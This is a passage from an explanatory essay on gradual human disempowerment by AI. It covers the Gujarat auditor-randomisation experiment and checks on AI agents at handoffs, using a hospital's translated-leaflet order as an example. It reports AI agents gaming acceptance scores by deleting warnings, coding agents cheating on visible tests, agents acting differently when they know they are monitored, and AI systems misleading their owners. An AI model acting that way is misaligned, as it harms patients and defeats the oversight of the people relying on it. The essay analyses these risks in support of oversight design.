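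Kulveit and colleagues have doubts about outside correction. Companies already use their money to influence the laws meant to restrain them, as the tobacco industry did for decades, but it is less clear that AI would make this influence strong enough to prevent correction. The weak point in the hospital's legal position was that nobody might find the fault in time. That lack of information could arise even if judges and legislators were entirely independent.

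### Does it matter how fast this happens?

*AI as Normal Technology* predicts that the economic effects of AI will take decades to arrive. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because owners first had to redesign buildings and reorganize work. Much of an organization's knowledge is unwritten, so each one has to work out for itself how to use AI. In August 2024, about 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but that use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

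The essay also says that people will keep a role at handoffs, increasingly specifying the work and overseeing it at the boundaries between systems as AI takes over more tasks. Companies will always be tempted to remove people and let the systems run from end to end. But the essay predicts that poorly controlled AI will be "too error prone to make business sense", which is nearly the opposite of what Alexander imagined.

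The essay concedes that if a person has to approve every action, the approval usually becomes a rubber stamp or the company loses to a less careful competitor. It considers audits, monitoring and automatic shutoffs more promising. It leaves military AI out of its analysis and accepts that a very large company could do enormous damage before its mistakes put it out of business.

The figures on working hours are two years old. In 2026, AI agents that worked with other companies still mostly dealt with people, as the essay would suggest. But adoption can be much faster inside a company, as it was among the software developers.

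If adoption is slow, regulators and customers have more time to discover what goes wrong. This is a good answer to Critch's fastest scenario, in which automated organizations transform the economy in about a year. It is a weaker answer to Kulveit and colleagues, who expect gradual change. Over 20 years, a hospital could make no obviously reckless decision and still lose every employee who remembered how to buy leaflets without an agent.

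### From poor quality to lost control

If 40% of the hospital's leaflets were faulty, patients would suffer and the hospital could face lawsuits, but its directors could still stop using the agents and hire translators. Similarly, advertisers wasted a lot of money on made-for-advertising sites, but they still controlled their budgets and changed what they bought when they discovered how much they were spending.

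People lose control when they can no longer tell that something is wrong, or can no longer do anything about it. In relative disempowerment, the milder form that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people remain wealthy and may even live better than today, but have less and less say over where the economy is going. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to obtain food, energy or land in an economy that no longer needs them.

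Poor quality alone wouldn't lead to either outcome. People would have to lose the ability to judge results independently, so that they could check one AI system only by asking another. Missing checks at handoffs make this more likely, because people learn what good work looks like partly by examining it. Going back would also have to be too expensive or dangerous. In one of Critch's versions, governments can't shut the companies down without fighting a civil war against them and the people who depend on them.

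Absolute disempowerment would also require the automated companies to survive without human workers or customers. They would need to run mines, power stations and chip factories, and repair whatever broke. Using agents to negotiate freight rates falls far short of this, since people still drive nearly all the trucks.

A loss of control would also require something to keep the companies working against people's interests. A critic of *Gradual Disempowerment* argued that the process it describes still ends in an ordinary alignment failure, because the last step requires AI systems that don't do what people want. He also thought that people had benefited from the economy even though it had never been very well aligned. One of the paper's authors replied that bureaucracies have always had to work through people, who can refuse to carry out an order. Software might not refuse, even if each system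 did exactly what its own user asked.

That reply explains how a government or company could become more dangerous to outsiders, but not why the company's owners would lose control of it, which was Christiano's question. For that to happen, the AI systems would have to ignore or mislead their owners, or the owners would have to be unable to coordinate with one another. The same would have to happen in most powerful countries, because otherwise some of them could intervene.

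The evidence from handoffs mainly concerns whether people can still judge the results. It is of little help in predicting whether robots will maintain themselves, AI systems will resist instructions, or governments will fail to act. There is reason to worry about the leaflets even if those developments are unlikely. Anyone who considers them likely for other reasons should worry more about missing checks, because the checks are one way to get an early warning.

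Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much money they spend without supervision. Those figures would measure how much people had delegated, but not whether they could do the work themselves again. The hospital could test that by having its staff buy leaflets without the agents for a month. If they managed, even slowly and at greater expense, the hospital would still control its purchasing. If nobody knew which translators to call or how to judge their work, the hospital would need to rebuild that knowledge before it could safely turn the agents off.

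## What would keep a working check at the handoff?

A hospital whose staff still know how to buy leaflets can decide where to put a check and who should do it. Most proposed checks between AI agents have not been put into practice. The best-tested remedy comes from pollution control in India, where the checkers were people paid by the companies they checked.

### Auditors the plants couldn't choose

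Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required plants likely to pollute heavily to send its pollution regulator a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. An auditor could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its certification for a false report. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors had presumably skipped measurements.

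Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. Their experiment covered 473 plants around two cities in 2009 and 2010. About half the plants, chosen by lottery, moved to a new system in which the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeats. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

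Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. The new system cut such false reports by 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution at the plants in the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring better auditors.

A companion report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), found that 73% of auditors' readings for particulates (the soot and dust in boiler smoke) under the old system fell in a narrow band just below the limit, compared with only 19% of readings from the repeat visits. Under the new system the figures were 39% and 14%, so some auditors were probably still adjusting their results.

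The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL, a research network the economists belong to, gives this as a 28% cut in emissions in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Nearly all of the fall came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its power in fewer than 10% of cases just above the limit, but in more than 70% of cases at over ten times the limit.

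The experiment can't show which part of the system mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped, but every auditor in the new system became eligible at the same time. A related trial roughly doubled the number of government inspections at another randomly chosen group of plants. In preliminary results, inspectors cited those plants for more violations, but serious penalties hardly increased and pollution didn't fall significantly.

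Proper audits cost about $400 more per plant per year, and the repeat visits cost another $180. Duflo and colleagues valued the reduction in pollution at $7,275 per plant but considered this figure too uncertain to prove that the benefits outweighed the costs.

In 2015, the regulator introduced random assignment and fixed fees across the state. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), the regulator had not introduced the repeat visits as of 2019, and its officials were still checking the reports from their desks. 3ie, which funded the study, suggests that a lack of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors, may explain this. Two other states considered similar reforms but did not adopt them.

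### What would carry over to AI evaluators?

Suppose the translation firm had to attach an AI reviewer's certificate to each delivery. If the firm could choose the reviewer, it could try several and attach the most lenient verdict. The hospital could prevent this by picking a reviewer at random from an approved list and paying the same fee whether the translation passes or fails.

Researchers have proposed similar rules for auditors of AI developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that auditors' pay not depend on their findings and that lead auditors own no shares in the company they audit. A hospital could likewise ask whether the company selling the AI reviewer also supplies the translation firm's agent. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends using auditors the developer didn't select. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024)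 predicts fewer conflicts of interest if a public body appoints the auditors, but warns that this could cause delays and might weaken their access to evidence.

Access is already a problem because developers decide who may examine their models and in what form, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out. The hospital's reviewer needs only the leaflet and the original to find a missing warning, but would need the firm's drafts and logs to find out whether the agent routinely deleted warnings. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) suggests that evaluators should be able to report "insufficient evidence" as a finding, so that a company can't pass by withholding information. The hospital could write the same rule into its contract.

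Other parts of the Gujarat system would be harder to copy. Choosing a reviewer at random achieves little if every reviewer on the list tends to miss the same faults. A bonus can't motivate a model, so it would have to go to the company that sells the review and can improve it. The repeat visits also worked only because engineers could measure the same chimney again by the same method. Somebody like the nurse would have to do the second reading of the leaflets.

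The experiment also dealt only with false reports about a written limit. It made auditors better at detecting breaches, but it didn't test whether the limit protected anyone's health. An honest certifier would still have reported that the faulty leaflet scored 88.

### How often to check

A buyer doesn't have to inspect everything to make cheating unprofitable. Suppose a seller gains g by gaming the score. If the buyer catches it, the seller loses that gain and pays a penalty of F. The buyer inspects a share p of deliveries, and an inspection finds the fault with probability d. The seller's expected profit from cheating is:

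(1 − p × d) × g − p × d × F

This is zero or less, so cheating doesn't pay, when:

p ≥ g ÷ (d × (g + F))

Suppose the translation firm saves $2,000 on an order by deleting awkward sentences, and the penalty is $18,000. The hospital inspects a delivery by having a nurse read 50 leaflets at $40 each, which costs $2,000.

| Chance that an inspection finds the fault (d) | Share of deliveries to inspect | Average inspection cost per delivery |
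|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12.5% | $250 |
| 0.3 | 33% | $667 |
| 0.2 | 50% | $1,000 |
| 0.1 | 100% | $2,000 |

If an inspection has less than a 10% chance of finding the fault, even inspecting every delivery won't deter the firm. The quality of the inspection therefore matters as much as its frequency. If ten of the 300 leaflets lack a warning, a random sample of 50 will include at least one of them about 84% of the time. If only one leaflet lacks a warning, the chance is 17%, though a firm that alters only one leaflet saves very little.

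A penalty of $18,000 is steep for a $10,000 order, and a small firm might refuse to sign. The prospect of losing the hospital's future business could serve as part of that penalty. A higher penalty allows fewer inspections, but more inspections won't deter anyone if the penalty is close to zero. This may be why the extra inspections in Gujarat had so little effect. Duflo and colleagues also cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, in which higher wages reduced corruption only when an audit was reasonably likely.

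The hospital can enforce a penalty only if the contract includes one. The contract would first have to require every dose and warning to appear in the translation, which would make the missing warning a breach.

Spot checks don't deter unfit deliveries that nobody intended. A firm that doesn't know its agent is deleting warnings can't decide to stop it, although a large penalty might persuade the firm to look. If the hospital ordered the wrong thing and the firm delivered it faithfully, there is nobody to deter. If the hospital inspected 12.5% of deliveries and each inspection had an 80% chance of catching an unfit one (d = 0.8), it would discover only one in ten unfit deliveries, and the other nine would reach patients.

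### Tests the seller hasn't seen

The hospital could also make its acceptance test harder to game by telling the firm that patients must be able to act correctly on each leaflet, but keeping the test questions secret. It might ask a volunteer who has read a leaflet, "How many tablets would you take if your kidneys were weak?" The editor could no longer delete the sentence with the answer without risking a failure.

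Some evidence suggests that hiding the details of a check works. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from coding agents, cheating almost disappeared, though the agents also did worse on ordinary problems. In Gujarat, auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its pollution controls that day, whereas the colleges visited unannounced.

An agent may also behave better when it can tell it is being tested. Reid and colleagues suggest changing only what an agent is told about monitoring, to see whether its behavior changes. The hospital can't do this to another company's agent, but it can make a test order look like any other.

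Somebody has to keep writing new questions for a secret test, because the firm learns one each time the hospital explains a rejection. Secret tests can also be unfair, like the coding test that required a function name nobody had mentioned. The hospital can make them fairer by publishing the standard and hiding only the questions.

A buyer can introduce secret tests on its own, though suppliers may charge more to cover the risk of an unexpected rejection. The tests also reflect only what their writer knows about the need, so the faulty leaflet will pass if nobody thinks to ask about kidneys.

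### Paying for what happens later

A buyer that can't describe a good leaflet in advance might still recognize its effects. The hospital could hold back $2,000 of the price for three months and release it if patients do well.

The accuracy bonuses in Gujarat are the closest evidence among these studies, but they rewarded auditors for matching a second measurement, not for cleaner air. Patients' health would be much harder to connect to a leaflet. Suppose 1,000 patients take the leaflets home, and 150 of them would normally return to the hospital within a month. Chance alone would typically move that number up or down by about 11. If five more returned because of the missing warning, the hospital probably wouldn't notice.

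A closer, more useful measure would be to have a nurse phone 40 patients with weak kidneys a week after they went home and ask how many tablets they were taking. The calls would take several hours, but a wrong answer would point directly to a fault in the leaflet or in how someone explained it.

Any outcome the hospital pays for also becomes a proxy. Medicare's private reviewers have a reason to deny care. A translation firm can't deny care, but it might refuse to work on leaflets for the sickest patients.

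A large buyer can offer such terms without anyone else's cooperation. Small suppliers may be unable to wait three months for their money, or unwilling to bear the risk that patients never read the leaflets. Those suppliers would probably raise their prices or sell to someone else.

### When to stop for a person

Reid and colleagues recommend that an organization define which of its agents' actions are consequential, such as purchases above a certain value, and require a person to approve them. They acknowledge that this slows the system and makes it harder to scale. Some freight brokers already keep people involved in hazardous or expensive loads, so such a rule is evidently workable for businesses, but this doesn't show how many mistakes the reviewers catch.

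Price can be a poor guide to the harm an order might do. An approval limit of $20,000 would let through a $10,000 order for 300 leaflets. An agent could stay below a lower limit by splitting the order, since each leaflet costs about $33.

A better test is often whether anyone can undo the action. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes stricter controls for irreversible tasks. An email draft, for example, can be changed or deleted until it is sent. By that test, the hospital's agent could receive the leaflets and store them on the ward's computer without approval, but a person would have to review them before any patient took one home.

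This is the only remedy here that could restore all four jobs people do at handoffs, provided the reviewer has enough time, knowledge and authority. An organization can adopt it alone because it applies only to that organization's agents.

### Shared words and time to object

Some mistakes happen because two agents use the same word differently. Reid and colleagues propose that trading partners define terms such as "delivery" and "authorise payment" in a shared agreement. Before a deal becomes binding, each agent would also send a structured acknowledgement of the terms, so that people or software could compare the acknowledgements.

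The acknowledgement would catch a disagreement over 300 or 3,000 copies, but it wouldn't help if both agents wrote "Friday" and meant different times. To prevent that, the hospital's agent would have to write "in the ward by 7 a.m. on Friday".

A clearance period is a delay before a deal takes effect, during which either side can object. Reid and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a company buying computer servers lets its agent spend up to $20,000, realizes partway through the negotiation that it meant $10,000, and lowers the limit. The agent, which checked its limit only at the start, then agrees to a price above the new limit. With a clearance period, the company might notice in time to cancel.

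But a clearance period only gives people a chance to check. If nobody opens the leaflets during a ten-day wait, the hospital will still have faulty leaflets at the end of it.

Reid and colleagues present these measures as design options but give no trial results. A company can write a glossary or delay its own approval on its own, but a shared vocabulary or a right to cancel needs the other side's agreement. Reid and colleagues expect a marketplace or a joint contract to provide most of these measures.

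### Verifying before the payment is final

RAILS, a protocol proposed by de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, would build the delay into the payment. The hospital and the firm would first sign an obligation that sets out the task, the acceptance criteria and the minimum grade of evidence. After the firm did the work, its agent would file the evidence and several checkers would examine it. The protocol would combine their verdicts into a decision on whether the firm had performed, who was at fault and how large any loss was.

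That decision would be provisional at first. It would become final only if the evidence met the agreed minimum grade, the checkers' combined confidence was high enough, no conflict between them remained, and the appeal period had ended. Until then, the payment system would keep any reversible payment open.

This would give the nurse time to object, but she would have to base her appeal on the signed obligation, which the faulty leaflets met. RAILS would also keep a record of each agent's reliability for use in later deals. The firm's agent could earn an excellent record by delivering leaflets that passed their tests even though the warnings were missing.

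The protocol would still help with a different problem. The parties have to settle the acceptance criteria before the work begins, so the nurse would have an obvious moment to add her own. But RAILS is an untested specification, and the hospital couldn't adopt it alone. The firm would have to sign the obligation, and a payment system would have to carry out the decisions.

### Deciding what to delegate

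The framework by Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind starts earlier, with the decision whether to delegate a task. An agent may do so only if someone can precisely verify the result. If verification would be too subjective, expensive or complicated, the agent keeps splitting the task until the available checks can cover each piece. It can also reserve some pieces for people. Tasks that are short, predictable and unimportant can skip this procedure, since arranging and verifying them might cost more than they are worth.

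Much of the hospital's order would suit this approach. Software can check that every dose in the original appears in the translation, and an AI reviewer can compare the warnings one by one. But the question of whether a worried patient can follow the leaflet doesn't split into checks like these. An agent that kept splitting it might end up measuring words per sentence, which would bring back the readability score. The framework would avoid this only if the agent recognized that the question needed a person.

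Tomašev and colleagues also want agents to notice when an acceptable-looking request is unclear, and then to reopen the terms by questioning it or asking a person. Current models generally carry out any request that doesn't break a fixed rule, so each agent in a chain can pass on an instruction that doesn't quite match what the first person wanted. The translation firm's agent might ask whether the hospital wanted a higher score if that meant losing a warning.

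*AESP* (2026), which proposes a payment protocol for agents, calls the framework conceptual and says its implementation remains open. A company could use the rules to plan its own agents' work, but the markets that Tomašev and colleagues imagine, in which agents bid for tasks and accept automated penalties, would need many participants.

### The cost of going first

The remedies differ in which of the four jobs they support and in how much cooperation they need.

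| Remedy | Job it mainly supports | Can one organization start alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks | Detecting breaches | A buyer can for its own orders |
| Spot checks with penalties | Detecting and deterring breaches | A buyer can if sellers accept the penalty |
| Secret tests | Noticing unfit work | A buyer can |
| Payment tied to outcomes | Noticing unfit work, but late | A buyer can if sellers can afford to wait |
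| Human review before irreversible steps | All four | Yes |
| Shared vocabulary and acknowledgements | Detecting breaches | No |
| Clearance periods | Any of the four, if someone looks | Only for its own approvals |
| RAILS | Detecting breaches | No |
| Delegation framework | Noticing unfit work and reopening the terms | Partly |

A buyer who checks carefully mostly spends extra money and time, but a seller who does so can lose the sale. The buying agents that Bansal and colleagues tested strongly favored the first offer, so a translation firm whose staff read every bid before sending it might lose to a faster firm that produces worse leaflets. Reid and colleagues describe a similar problem when agents share a limited resource. Organizations whose agents hold back soon lose out to those whose agents don't, so the researchers want the shared rules to bind everyone.

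Walmart can make its suppliers accept a new check, but a hospital placing a $10,000 order may not have that power. Several hospitals could act together by keeping a common list of reviewers, assigning them at random and paying them from a shared fund, as the researchers did in Gujarat. The hospitals would also have to pay for the rechecks, which the regulator in Gujarat never introduced.

Gujarat had an audit system to repair because a court had ordered audits after farmers sued the state in 1995 over factory waste in an irrigation canal. According to 3ie, the two states that decided against the reforms had neither a court order nor existing auditors. Hospitals may face less pressure of this kind, because a patient can't see a sentence that an agent has deleted.
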